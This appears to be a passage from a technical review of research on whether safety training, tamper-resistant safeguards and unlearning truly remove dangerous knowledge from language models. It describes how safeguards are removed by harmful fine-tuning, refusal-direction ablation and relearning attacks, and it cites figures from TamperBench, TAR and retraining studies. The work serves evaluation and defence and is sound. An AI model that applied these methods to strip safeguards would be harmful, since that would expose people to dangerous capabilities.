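Two models can refuse equally often after the same safety training and still retain traces of different earlier training. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DANGERLENS* using Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion weights. They gave one copy of each model safety training on 1,000 examples. They trained a second copy on 1,000 harmful answers before giving it the same safety training. Both copies then complied with fewer than 0.5% of harmful requests on a standard test.

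The researchers then gave the models 800 prompts covering eight kinds of harm. At four points in each answer, they used the Jacobian lens to list the 20 words ranked highest at each layer. Without being told which copy a word came from, a separate language model judged whether it named a concrete harmful goal, or a means to one, that was relevant to the prompt. The measure was the average number of such words per list, across layers from 45% to 90% of the way through the network.

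At all three sizes, the copies previously trained on harmful material had more of these words. The average difference was about 0.07 words per list for the smallest model, 0.11 for the middle one and 0.07 for the largest, or roughly one extra word in every nine to fifteen lists. For one refusal, for instance, the lens detected the word "phishing" in 5 of 72 lists. The copies also responded differently to new harmful training. After 200 examples, the middle-sized model complied with 45% of harmful requests if it had been trained on such material before and 33% if it had not.

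The internal difference is small, and its size depends on the lens used to measure it. It vanished for the smallest model and shrank by more than half for the other two when measured with the simpler logit lens. It grew at every model size when a single Jacobian lens, fitted to the original model, was applied to both copies. Two of the eight kinds of harm showed the opposite pattern in the largest model. The overall direction seems fairly reliable, but the exact numbers deserve less weight.

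The role of the words is also hard to determine. The judge saw only the prompt and the word, so it would classify "phishing" as a harmful means whether the model was preparing to help or recognizing a request it should refuse. Still, Yang and colleagues establish that equal refusal rates can hide differences in training history, and that the safety training they used did not erase those differences.

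### What would show removal

Methods that act on activations seem to have a deeper effect than ordinary refusal training. They keep working after a harmful answer has begun, and they resist many attacks that their designers did not train against. Removing the refusal directions barely changed models trained against updated probes, but it made a standard Llama model far more harmful.

Some evidence suggests that methods that change internal representations suppress capabilities rather than remove them. Some attacks still succeed, protection varies with the training examples, and brief retraining restores much of the performance that latent adversarial training had helped to suppress. O'Brien and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning soon undid circuit breaking. These results are consistent with a model that still has the knowledge but has become worse at using it to answer, though they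 don't prove that every method of this kind must fail.

To show that knowledge was removed, researchers would need to compare the safeguarded model with one that never learned the material, as Jain and colleagues did with their stories. Probes should recover no more of that knowledge from the safeguarded model than from the other. The probes would have to test for the knowledge itself, such as the correct answer to a technical question, since both models might recognize the subject as dangerous. The result should hold across layers, prompts and kinds of probe, because any single probe can miss something.

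Even if the examined activations show no trace of the knowledge, the weights could still hold it. If the knowledge is gone, the safeguarded model should also take as long to relearn the material as a model that never had it. The original experiments on circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and probe-based training did not include this comparison, so their low attack success rates do not establish whether the knowledge was removed.

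## Refusal and representation-level safeguards after retraining

Fine-tuning can usually undo an open-weight model's safety training with little data and little loss of general ability. This is true of both ordinary refusal training and methods that act on activations. Defenses built to withstand fine-tuning do somewhat better, but the best-known one makes the model noticeably worse at other tasks.

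### Why retraining is a stronger test than prompting

Someone who can only send prompts has to search for wording that brings out a forbidden answer, and nobody can try every prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe.

A tester who can fine-tune the model can train it on examples of the behavior they want instead of searching for a prompt that elicits it. Each training step adjusts the weights to make those examples more likely. Che and colleagues compare this kind of testing to designing a building to bear several times its expected load.

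Testing a safeguard with prompt attacks can give very different results from testing it by tampering with the model's weights or activations. Che and colleagues used circuit breaking to suppress biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model's score on a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for knowledge of dangerous biology fell from 70% to 26%, where guessing gives 25%. The best of five kinds of prompt attack raised the score to 28%, while the best of six kinds of tampering raised it to 66%.

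Fine-tuning can also teach a model new skills, so recovering a skill this way is good evidence that the model still had it, but only if the training was too short or too far off the subject to have taught it. Che and colleagues used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, which are unlikely to have contained the answers to a broad biology exam. O'Brien and colleagues' result is even harder to explain as new learning, because fine-tuning on text with no biology in it was enough to undo circuit breaking.

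### Dangerous ability before and after

For ordinary refusal training, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured separately what a model knows and what it is willing to say. They tested Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They had full access to the weights and removed the safeguards either by fine-tuning, in one case on just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, or by removing the refusal direction. Their measure of dangerous ability is

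E = a × c

where a is the model's accuracy on the multiple-choice test and c is the share of openly dangerous questions it agrees to answer. The safety gap is the difference in E before and after the safeguards come off.

Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, which on biology ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. The researchers read each answer from the probabilities the model assigned to the four options, so a tendency to refuse could not lower measured accuracy. Compliance, however, rose from under 5% in most of the original models to as much as 95%. Safety training had made the models less likely to answer without removing the underlying knowledge.

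The gap also widened with model size in both families. Suppose removing the safeguards raised compliance from 5% to 95% in two models, a smaller one with 55% accuracy and a larger one with 85%. The gap would be about 0.50 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger, because the larger model would answer more questions correctly when it complied. With safeguards on, E stayed below 0.05 for most of the Llama models, whatever their size. A developer who tested the models only with safeguards on would see almost no increase in danger from one size to the next.

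E is a rough measure. A model that guessed every answer and never refused would score 0.25. The accuracy figure also comes from harmless questions, and Dombrowski and colleagues note that E overstates the danger if models are worse at answering dangerous ones. Fine-tuning also typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points. The loss was smaller in larger models, and not every way of removing safeguards caused it.

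### Training against simulated tampering

In a 2024 talk, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, recalled that the safeguards of Meta's Llama 2 were quite robust against prompts but could be removed with a couple of steps of fine-tuning. He thought someone had done so within a week of the release. He and his colleagues developed Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) to build safeguards that would survive such fine-tuning. TAR includes the attack in the training, as Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) describe in a paper with the same title as the talk.

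The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. They fine-tune a copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and check how much of the forbidden ability has returned. They then adjust the original so that a copy attacked in the same way would show less of it, and repeat the process hundreds of times with different attacks. In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that make this total as small as possible:

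λ₁ · average over attacks A of L_TR( A(θ) ) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

Here A(θ) is the model after attack A. L_TR is high when the attacked model has recovered the forbidden ability, and L_retain is high when the unattacked model has lost abilities it should keep. The two λ's set how much weight each loss gets.

TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the model's weights, because computing exactly how a change to the original weights θ would carry through 64 steps of an attacker's training is impractical. It calculates which adjustment would improve the attacked copy and makes the same adjustment to the original.

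The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues tried an earlier approach that rewarded the model for making the attacker's prediction error large. The model learned to make the error very large for the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then quickly recovered. For dangerous knowledge, rewarding entropy worked better. Entropy measures uncertainty and is highest when the attacked model assigns every possible next token the same probability. With this reward, the simulated attacker eventually failed over all 64 steps.

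They then tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long and some as long as 5,000. The biology results below include the unlearning method RMU for comparison:

| Safeguard | General knowledge | Biology test before tampering | Biology test after tampering (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
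| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Tampering removed almost all of RMU's protection, while most of TAR's survived. But TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by more than 12 points. Tamirisa and colleagues observe that overwriting a model with noise would make it strongly tamper-resistant but useless. So some of TAR's resistance may come from general damage to the model.

TAR helped less with refusals. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against a TAR model, 72.5% against an ordinary refusal-trained model, and 84.8% against a model with circuit breakers. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR's protection varied when an attack differed from the ones they had simulated, though they expected later work to fix this.

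### The TamperBench results

*TamperBench* is the broadest outside test of these defenses. It applied nine kinds of tampering to each of 21 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights. Eight kinds fine-tuned the model, two of them on harmless data only, and the ninth altered the model's internal representations while it ran. The study tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and tampering, more than 7,500 runs in total.

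They kept the setting that produced the most harmful model without lowering its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than 10%. Without that limit, the results could be misleading. One Qwen model became very compliant, but its score fell from 59% to 18%, which would probably make it of little use to an attacker.

The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1. A language model grades each answer on whether it is a refusal, how specific it is and how convincing it is. In the worst case, all 21 models scored above 0.74. Those with 7 billion or 8 billion weights and no added defense reached 0.86 to 0.90. One of them, Mistral-7B-Instruct, had scored 0.64 before anyone tampered with it, so it had little protection to begin with.

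Five of the 21 models were hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including ones with circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and TAR. The researchers used the copies that the defenses' designers had published, so a faulty reconstruction can't explain the results. The undefended model reached 0.88. TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, the clearest improvement of the five, but its general score was only 18% even before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and TAR's score rose to 24% when a grader ignored the format.

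If safety training permanently removed something from a model, the trained model should end up less harmful than its base model after the same tampering. In the Qwen3 family, the trained models did end up slightly less harmful. The 4-billion-weight model reached 0.85, compared with 0.89 for its base model. In the Llama family, the trained models generally ended up slightly more harmful than their base models. They refused about as often after tampering but gave better answers, presumably because the same training had also taught them to be helpful.

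*TamperBench* also applied seven defenses to each of three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks without damaging the model. Some worked against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and to data that was 2% harmful. A defense called Booster, tuned for this attack, cut one Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. But every defense tuned this way still allowed a score of at least 0.82 against the full-strength version. Such defenses could therefore be useful against accidents, or for a company that sells fine-tuning and screens its customers' data, but they offer little protection against someone who has the weights and is determined to misuse them.

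The scores are better evidence of willingness than of skill, because an answer can be specific and convincing but wrong, and nobody checked whether the instructions would work. The scores also depend on the grader. A second automatic grader rated TAR much more favorably, giving it an average of 0.41 under deliberate tampering, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model.

The models are also small compared with the leading open-weight ones. In preliminary tests with 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, both higher than the 8-billion-parameter models from the same families under the same kind of tampering. These results give no sign that larger size protects a model, but they cover only two models.

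### How the claims shrank

Defenses against tampering have repeatedly looked stronger in their designers' tests than in outside tests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, found that papers on defenses often report resistance to harmful fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. The best result they know of from outside testers is resistance to several hundred fine-tuning steps. A single step can use dozens of examples, so the different units may explain part of the gap. They can't explain all of it, because the designers of TAR, one such defense, reported resistance to as many as 5,000 steps.

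Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined TAR and another defense in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, this work showed that small differences in an attacker's training settings could be enough to remove such safeguards. Qi, Wei and colleagues warn against relying too much on these methods in their current state and advise researchers to make claims only about narrow, well-defined threats they have rigorously examined.

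TAR's designers added new attacks to their tests whenever they found one that broke an earlier version. Che and colleagues partly confirmed the designers' result, since only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised a TAR model's biology score by more than 10 points. But their TAR models had poor basic fluency. The one they reported scored 0.12 out of 1 for conversation, compared with 0.78 for the original model, so they did not consider its robustness much of an achievement.

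Developers can only simulate attacks they have thought of, so an attacker can try others. Stack canaries and address randomization had the same problem.

Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If so, defenses can only make this harder, and they are unsure whether defenses can make it hard enough. Even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

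Developers rarely test whether safeguards survive harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of such a test before release.

### Predicting failures under prompts

These results may be relevant even to a company that keeps its weights private and sells no fine-tuning. Che and colleagues tested whether such a company could use tampering to learn about its models' vulnerability to prompt attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

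The researchers tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from which they or others had tried to remove dangerous biology knowledge. Eight removal methods were represented, including circuit breaking and TAR. The researchers ran five prompt attacks and six kinds of tampering on each model. None of the methods had trained the models against these prompt attacks, so the attacks could stand in for future ones. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack.

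For a harder test, team members from the UK AI Security Institute used prompt attacks they kept secret from their co-authors. Fine-tuning still did at least as well as these attacks on 60 of the 65. A model that withstands fine-tuning is therefore likely to withstand prompt attacks too.

Fine-tuning on harmful material gives a cautious estimate of the risk from prompts. Milder tampering, such as fine-tuning on unrelated text, better showed which models were more vulnerable. The researchers also used each model's results on four other attacks to predict its worst result under prompts. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77 when all four attacks used prompts and 0.83 when some used tampering, a modest gain. Three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked, which suggests that quite different attacks exploit related weaknesses.

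There is less evidence on refusals. Che and colleagues ran the same attacks on nine more versions of Llama, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning attacks again tended to work better than prompts, but nine models were too few to establish whether the success of one kind of attack predicted the success of the other. Every model in the study was derived from the same 8-billion-parameter model, so other model families may behave differently.

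A cautious estimate of what a model can be made to do can also be far too high for people who can only send prompts. Fine-tuning and other tampering brought the circuit-broken model's biology score back to 66%, but the best prompt attack got it only to 28%. As long as the weights stay private, 28% is closer to what users can get out of the model, though a better prompt could raise it.

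## Unlearning tested by retraining

Unlearning aims more directly at removal than other post-training methods do. Researchers often judge it by how badly the model answers questions on the forbidden subject afterward. In a stricter test, they retrain the model on some of the unlearned facts and check whether it recovers others. With common unlearning methods, most of the other facts return, at least if the model learned them in pretraining.

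### How unlearning methods work

Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model on two losses at once, one for the forget set and one for the retain set. They differ mainly in how they treat the forget set.

Gradient difference reverses ordinary training. A model's loss on a text measures how improbable the model finds it, and training normally lowers that loss. Gradient difference raises it on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set, by minimizing

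L = −L_forget + α · L_retain

where α sets how much the retain set counts. If α is zero, the method becomes gradient ascent, which only drives up the loss on the forget set. Suppose a model gives the correct year of some event a probability of 90%. Its loss on the year is then 0.15 bits. At a probability of 1% the loss is 6.6 bits, and at one in a million it is about 20 bits. The loss has no ceiling, so training always gains something by making the year less likely still, and too much of it ruins the model.

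Negative preference optimization (NPO) avoids this by using half of the DPO formula. It treats the forgotten text y as a rejected answer and supplies no preferred answer to replace it:

L_forget = −log σ( −c · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) )

Once the text is much less likely than it was under the original model π₀, this loss is close to zero, so further training does little to lower the text's probability.

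Another approach is to train the model on wrong answers. If a multiple-choice question about when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain offers 1975, 1978, 1971 and 1973, the developer trains the model on three false sentences, one for each wrong year. Even if this works well, it could leave a clue in the weights, because the correct year is the only option the training left out.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works on activations. As *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes it, RMU pushes the activations for forget-set text toward a random vector and holds those for retain-set text near their original values. If h is the activation in the model under training and h₀ the activation in the original model, the losses are

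L_forget = ‖h − c·u‖²

L_retain = ‖h − h₀‖²

and training minimizes L_forget + α · L_retain. Here u is a random direction of length one that stays fixed throughout training, and c sets how far along it the target lies, according to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025). Suppose activations had only two numbers and the target c·u were (8, 6). Training would move the activation for a sentence about one virus from (3, 4) toward (8, 6), and the activation for a sentence about another virus from (5, 1) toward the same point. The later layers would then struggle to tell the two sentences apart.

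*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced RMU and a widely used test of dangerous knowledge. An early version of RMU pushed activations toward those of a "novice" in the subject instead of in a random direction. It changed the weights in only three neighboring layers.

The first version of the test had 4,157 four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its designers left out the most sensitive information and asked about related knowledge instead. The TAR experiments and those of Che and colleagues, both described earlier, used its biology questions. *The WMDP Benchmark* argues that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for malicious use. That doesn't follow if unlearning can lower the score while leaving the knowledge in the weights.

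### Deeb and Roger's experiment

Deeb and Roger, who define removal as leaving no information about a fact in the weights, designed a retraining test to estimate how much remains. They ran it mainly on Llama 3 8B:

1. They collected facts that don't help with one another, so that knowing some of them gives no clue to the rest, and divided them into five groups of 157.
2. They made the model unlearn all five groups.
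3. They retrained it on four of the groups, or 628 facts.
4. They tested it on the remaining 157, which it had not seen since the unlearning.
5. They put the original model through the same retraining and test, for comparison.

Retraining on the 628 facts can't teach the model the other 157. But if unlearning trained the model to withhold such facts in general, retraining it to state some of them may lead it to state the rest too.

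Earlier tests measured how quickly a model relearned the forgotten material. Their results were hard to interpret because nobody knew how many steps a model without the knowledge would need. Researchers also had to keep the retraining short to avoid teaching the model the answers. Deeb and Roger could retrain for much longer because the facts they retrained on were independent of the ones they tested.

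They used four sets of facts:

| Set | Contents | How the model learned them | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major 20th-century events | Pretraining | At least 88% |
| MMLU | Questions from a broad test of academic and professional knowledge | Pretraining | At least 88% |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP | Pretraining | At least 88% |
| Random Birthdays | Birth years of invented people | Fine-tuning | Under 35% for two methods, high for RMU |

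Independent questions were hard to obtain. For the WMDP set, Deeb and Roger discarded questions that tested skills or resembled other questions, which left 785 of 3,260. For MMLU, they sorted the subjects into ten broad categories and used different categories for retraining, testing and the retain set.

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, which were gradient difference, training on wrong answers, and RMU. They set the strength of each so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. They used plain sentences to unlearn the facts but four-choice questions to retrain and test the model, so a method could not succeed just by disrupting one format.

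RMU and gradient difference sharply lowered accuracy on the facts targeted for unlearning, and training on wrong answers lowered it less. After retraining, accuracy on the three pretrained sets returned nearly to its original level regardless of the unlearning method.

The need to protect other knowledge does not explain this result. When Deeb and Roger increased RMU's strength until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, the level expected from guessing, retraining still brought back most of the forgotten years. Retraining a model published by RMU's designers also recovered most of its lost accuracy. Finally, they tested a defense that other researchers had built to resist fine-tuning. After searching a wider range of training settings, they raised the defended model's accuracy to that of the original model given the same retraining.

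### Correcting for guesses

Deeb and Roger's recovery rate compares two scores on the 157 test facts, both measured after retraining:

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model) / (accuracy of the original model)

In a hypothetical example, the original model scores 60% and the unlearned model 53%, so the recovery rate is 53/60, or 88%. Random guessing on four-choice questions scores about 25%, so even perfect unlearning would give a recovery rate of about 25/60, or 42%.

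Subtracting the guessing score g from both accuracies corrects for this:

corrected rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model − g) / (accuracy of the original model − g)

In the example, that is (53 − 25)/(60 − 25) = 28/35, or 80%. A model that can answer 47% of the questions and picks at random on the rest scores 60%, and one that can answer 37% scores 53%. The unlearned model can therefore still answer about four-fifths of the questions that the original model could answer without guessing.

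The correction matters more when the original model was weak. If it had scored only 40%, an uncorrected rate of 88% would fall to 68%. The rate is also imprecise because the test sets are small. Deeb and Roger put the uncertainty in each accuracy at up to about 5.5 percentage points. In the earlier example, an error of that size in the unlearned model's score alone would put the corrected rate between 64% and 96%. Neither the correction nor this uncertainty changes the conclusion that much of the knowledge was still there.

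### Facts that a model learned recently

Retraining gave a different result for the birthdays. Deeb and Roger had generated the names and years at random, so the model could not have known them from pretraining and first had to be taught them by fine-tuning. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, retraining recovered less than 35%, a figure not corrected for guessing. If the original model remembered nearly every birthday, guessing alone would give about 25%, so these methods left little that retraining could recover. After RMU, retraining still recovered a high percentage.

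Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, so further fine-tuning can easily remove them. That would fit Jain and colleagues' evidence that fine-tuning adds a thin layer to what a model already has. But Deeb and Roger's result comes from only one data set, which they had to correct. In an earlier version, some names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining seemed to recover the facts there too. A reviewer's question led them to the duplicates, and removing these changed the result.

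Many researchers test unlearning on invented facts because they know where the model learned them. If Deeb and Roger are right, such tests make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for dangerous knowledge, which models usually learn in pretraining.

### What recovered answers prove

Retraining could raise a model's score by teaching it the test format rather than by recovering facts. Comparing the retrained model with the original partly controls for this, since both get the same practice. Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never learned the birthdays, and its best score was 31.2%, so practicing the format added little beyond guessing. The low recovery of birthdays after two of the methods is further evidence, because format practice should have raised those scores too.

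However, the control covers only the birthdays. Some questions in the other sets may contain hints, such as three implausible options. A model without the facts might score 35% instead of 25% on such questions, which would lower the corrected rate in the worked example from 80% to (53 − 35)/(60 − 35), or 72%. To measure the baseline, researchers would need a model whose pretraining data did not include the facts.

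Another objection is that a model may pick the right option without being able to use the fact. In a small 2026 study posted on an online forum, a researcher recovered biology answers from models that had undergone RMU or a variant of it, by altering their activations. The researcher judged only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers genuine, because in the rest the model's explanation contradicted the answer or failed to support it. But only 60% to 63% of the answers that the same models had given correctly all along met this standard, so much of the incoherence seems to reflect damage from the unlearning rather than lucky guessing.

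Multiple-choice scores probably overstate how useful a recovered model would be to someone who needs correct explanations. They are better evidence of whether the facts are still in the weights, because a model can't consistently pick the right answers to independent questions unless it has some information about them. The forum study also fine-tuned the RMU model on school mathematics problems, which would not have taught it biology, and its biology score rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, compared with 73.2% before unlearning.

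Failure to recover a fact is harder to interpret. Deeb and Roger checked whether their test could detect knowledge they knew was present. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained the other half to unlearn some of the birthdays while retaining others. The unlearned birthdays therefore had to remain in the frozen weights. Accuracy on them fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

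The test passed that check, but Deeb and Roger expect that it could miss facts if a method hid each one in a different part of the network. Retraining on 628 facts might then not help uncover the rest.

### Recoverable or destructive

Later studies have found the same weakness with other methods and data. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) retrained unlearned models on 10% or 30% of the forget set and tested them on the rest. In the worst case, accuracy on the remaining facts rose from 0% to above 60%. Even retraining on harmless data restored some of the knowledge in most of the models. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that training on ten unrelated examples restored most of an RMU model's hazardous capabilities. According to the paper, NPO is vulnerable partly because it leaves the weights at a point where a small change can reverse the unlearning.

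Stronger unlearning may also remove abilities that developers wanted to keep. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examined this trade-off in three models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters. It tested six methods, including RMU and versions of gradient ascent and NPO, on news articles, the Harry Potter books, and the WMDP biology questions.

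To see what unlearning had changed, Zhang and colleagues deleted words from a question one at a time and measured how much less likely the model's answer became. A large drop meant that the model had relied on that word. After unlearning, models relied on much the same words as before in 69.6% of the news questions they still answered correctly, and in 35.4% of those they now got wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that unlearning works largely by breaking the link between certain words in a question and the answer. The pattern was much weaker for the WMDP questions, at 24.3% and 18.0% respectively.

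They then changed only the prompt and recovered, on average, 51.2% of the seemingly forgotten answers about news, 30.7% about the books and 54.4% about biology. They designed the prompts using the original model, which an outside attacker might not have. They also tried several prompts per question, so some of the correct answers to four-choice biology questions may have been lucky guesses. Still, the unlearned model gave these answers with no change to its weights, so it can't have learned them through retraining.

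Zhang and colleagues regularly measured during training how many answers they could recover and how many had become irrelevant or meaningless. One version of NPO at first left mostly recoverable answers, and later mostly irrelevant or meaningless ones. RMU produced fewer irrelevant or meaningless answers but left more that could be recovered. No method got both numbers close to zero.

They attribute the damage to losses that penalize every word in a forbidden text. In "The WHO was founded in 1948", only the name and the year carry the fact, but gradient ascent also makes "was" and "in" less likely. Deeb and Roger applied the loss only to the year, both with gradient difference and with training on wrong answers, and it made no significant difference. This suggests that penalizing the other words is not the whole problem.

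### Forgotten facts in agents

Agents write down their reasoning, call tools and read the results, so a secret can appear in places that an ordinary test doesn't check. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such leaks using 5,000 invented people, each with a birth date, address, occupation and employer. The agents were supposed to forget 1,000 of them and remember the other 4,000. A secret counted as leaked if it appeared in the agent's reasoning, tool calls, tool results, search results or final answer, or in a summary the researchers asked for afterwards.

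The measured leak rate depended heavily on which outputs the researchers checked. They first tested an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B before any unlearning, with the secrets stored in its weights. It revealed the secret in its final answer on 15.2% of questions, and in either the final answer or the summaries on 68.2%.

Yu and colleagues tested 13 methods on secrets in the weights and, where a method could apply, on secrets in the prompt or in a store that the agent could search. One method, which deletes sensitive steps from the agent's reasoning, cut leaks in the final answer from 83.2% to 46.3% of questions when the secrets were in a database. The overall leak rate stayed at about 86% because the secrets still appeared in the database's replies. Editing the weights could not fix that, since the agent was looking the secrets up.

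They also applied 20 published methods, including RMU, to secrets stored in the weights of three models. None demonstrably removed the secrets. In 32 of the 60 combinations of method and model, the agent failed to complete at least half of its runs, either on the people it was meant to forget or on those it was meant to remember. The Llama agent was already failing about half the time before unlearning, so its failures afterward may be weak evidence about the method. No method ranked first on more than one model.

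The most direct test of removal compared five simpler methods with a reference model that had never seen the people to be forgotten. On four-choice questions about those people, the original Llama model scored 100% and the reference model 11%. Two versions of NPO, and a method that trains the model to reply "I don't know", left the score at 95% to 98%. Gradient ascent and gradient difference lowered it only to about 60%, even though they almost destroyed the model's general usefulness.

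NPO did better on Mistral-7B, where the score fell to 40%, compared with 14% for that model's reference. The model kept most of its usefulness when answering questions directly, but it failed on 55% of its runs as an agent.

The most successful of the 13 methods that worked without being given a perfect detector inside the model leaves the weights unchanged. It detects questions about people the model should forget and scrambles their names before the model processes them. It stopped nearly all leaks, though it often disrupted the agents too. Yu and colleagues specified exactly which questions to block. A real system would have to identify them itself and would probably do worse. The method is a kind of input filter, so the secrets remain in the weights.

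K-Bench is easier to pass than Deeb and Roger's test because its testers could only read text and did not retrain the models. A method could pass it and still leave every secret in the weights. Yu and colleagues had also added the secrets by fine-tuning, which may make them easier to remove than pretrained facts. Both points make the failures stronger evidence against the methods. But Yu and colleagues gave the methods similar amounts of training instead of tuning each one, and ten of their versions differed from the published originals. The results are therefore a better guide to the field as a whole than to the best any one method can do.

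### Whether any method has passed

No method that edits a pretrained model has yet been shown to remove pretrained knowledge under a strong retraining test while leaving the model useful. In such a test, outsiders would retrain the model, trying many settings, on facts independent of the ones they test. The method would pass if they recovered no more than they could from a model that never had the knowledge. Unlearning followed by distillation is a separate case because it trains a new model on the unlearned model's outputs.

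The result can depend on the retraining data. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared retraining on the retain set, on the forget set, and on both. Some models seemed robust when the attacker had only the retain set but recovered most of the forgotten content when the attacker had both. Some of that recovery may be new learning if the retraining data includes the same facts as the test, a problem that Deeb and Roger's split avoids.

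Several recent methods have slowed the return of unlearned behavior without preventing it. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), a deceptive behavior appeared in at most 3.3% of answers after retraining on ten of the original examples, but was back in 88.3% after twenty-five. Someone with the weights could easily supply the additional fifteen examples.

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that none of the methods it tested, including its own, withstood 200 steps of fine-tuning. Its method, K-FADE, was the most resistant to training on general encyclopedia text, but training on harmless biology papers still weakened it. Unlearning can still be useful without being permanent, because the developer can save the change it made to the weights and add it again after any later fine-tuning. In the paper, this lowered the biology score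 even in models that had just trained on the forget set. A company that sells fine-tuning and keeps the weights could do this with little computation after every customer's training run. It would not help with an open-weight model, because whoever fine-tunes it has no reason to add the change back.

The strongest candidate is MCU. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which introduces it, argues that other methods alter mainly the dominant components of a model's activations and neglect the minor ones. The paper uses Deeb and Roger's retraining test and then a harder one, in which the attacker also has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce its activations. Both tests measure accuracy on facts that the attacker did not use. When gradient ascent was the unlearning method, accuracy returned nearly to its original level. Adding MCU to the next-best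 method made the recovery several times smaller on both data sets.

This is a stress test rather than a realistic threat, because an attacker who had the original model would not need to repair the unlearned one. That makes MCU's result more impressive, but some accuracy still came back, and the evidence comes from the method's designers. As with TAR, outside tests may be less favorable, and MCU needs them before anyone can say that it removes knowledge.

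## Models trained without the dangerous material

Retraining tests need a comparison, because enough fine-tuning can teach almost any model something new. The natural comparison is a model that never saw the dangerous material, which developers can create by filtering the pretraining data. They can also release the filtered model, so filtering is a safeguard as well as a way to measure removal. Filtered models withstand fine-tuning better than models that received safeguards only after pretraining. But someone who has the weights and the missing text can still teach a filtered model the material, and for the models studied so far the computing costs less than $100.

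### Why ignorance is the yardstick

Suppose a developer has tried to remove a subject from a model, and the model then needs N tokens of fine-tuning to reach a certain score on that subject. An otherwise identical model that never learned the subject needs N₀ tokens. The useful quantity is the ratio

N / N₀

If the first model needs 1 million tokens and the second needs 10 million, the ratio is 0.1, and the first model's weights must still contain something that helps. If the ratio is 1, the test provides no evidence that anything is left.

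This comparison is expensive because it requires pretraining a second model. Researchers therefore use fairly small models and harmless stand-ins for dangerous subjects. The comparison also depends on how well the filter works. The filter may miss some of the material, and the model may infer part of the missing material from the remaining text.

### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens. To filter the pretraining text, a program first searched every document for terms from a list about the unwanted biology. It kept any document with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the text. A small classifier then selected which of the remaining documents to remove, using less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

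Their strictest filter didn't use the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, over 8% of the total. Much of that text was harmless, but the researchers found no loss of ability outside biology in models trained without it.

The researchers had to fix the standard test before they could trust its scores. Someone who always picked the longest answer would get 46% of its four-choice questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models scored at about chance.

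O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, over about 10,000 steps, with full access to the weights. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Their four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours in total on two processors.

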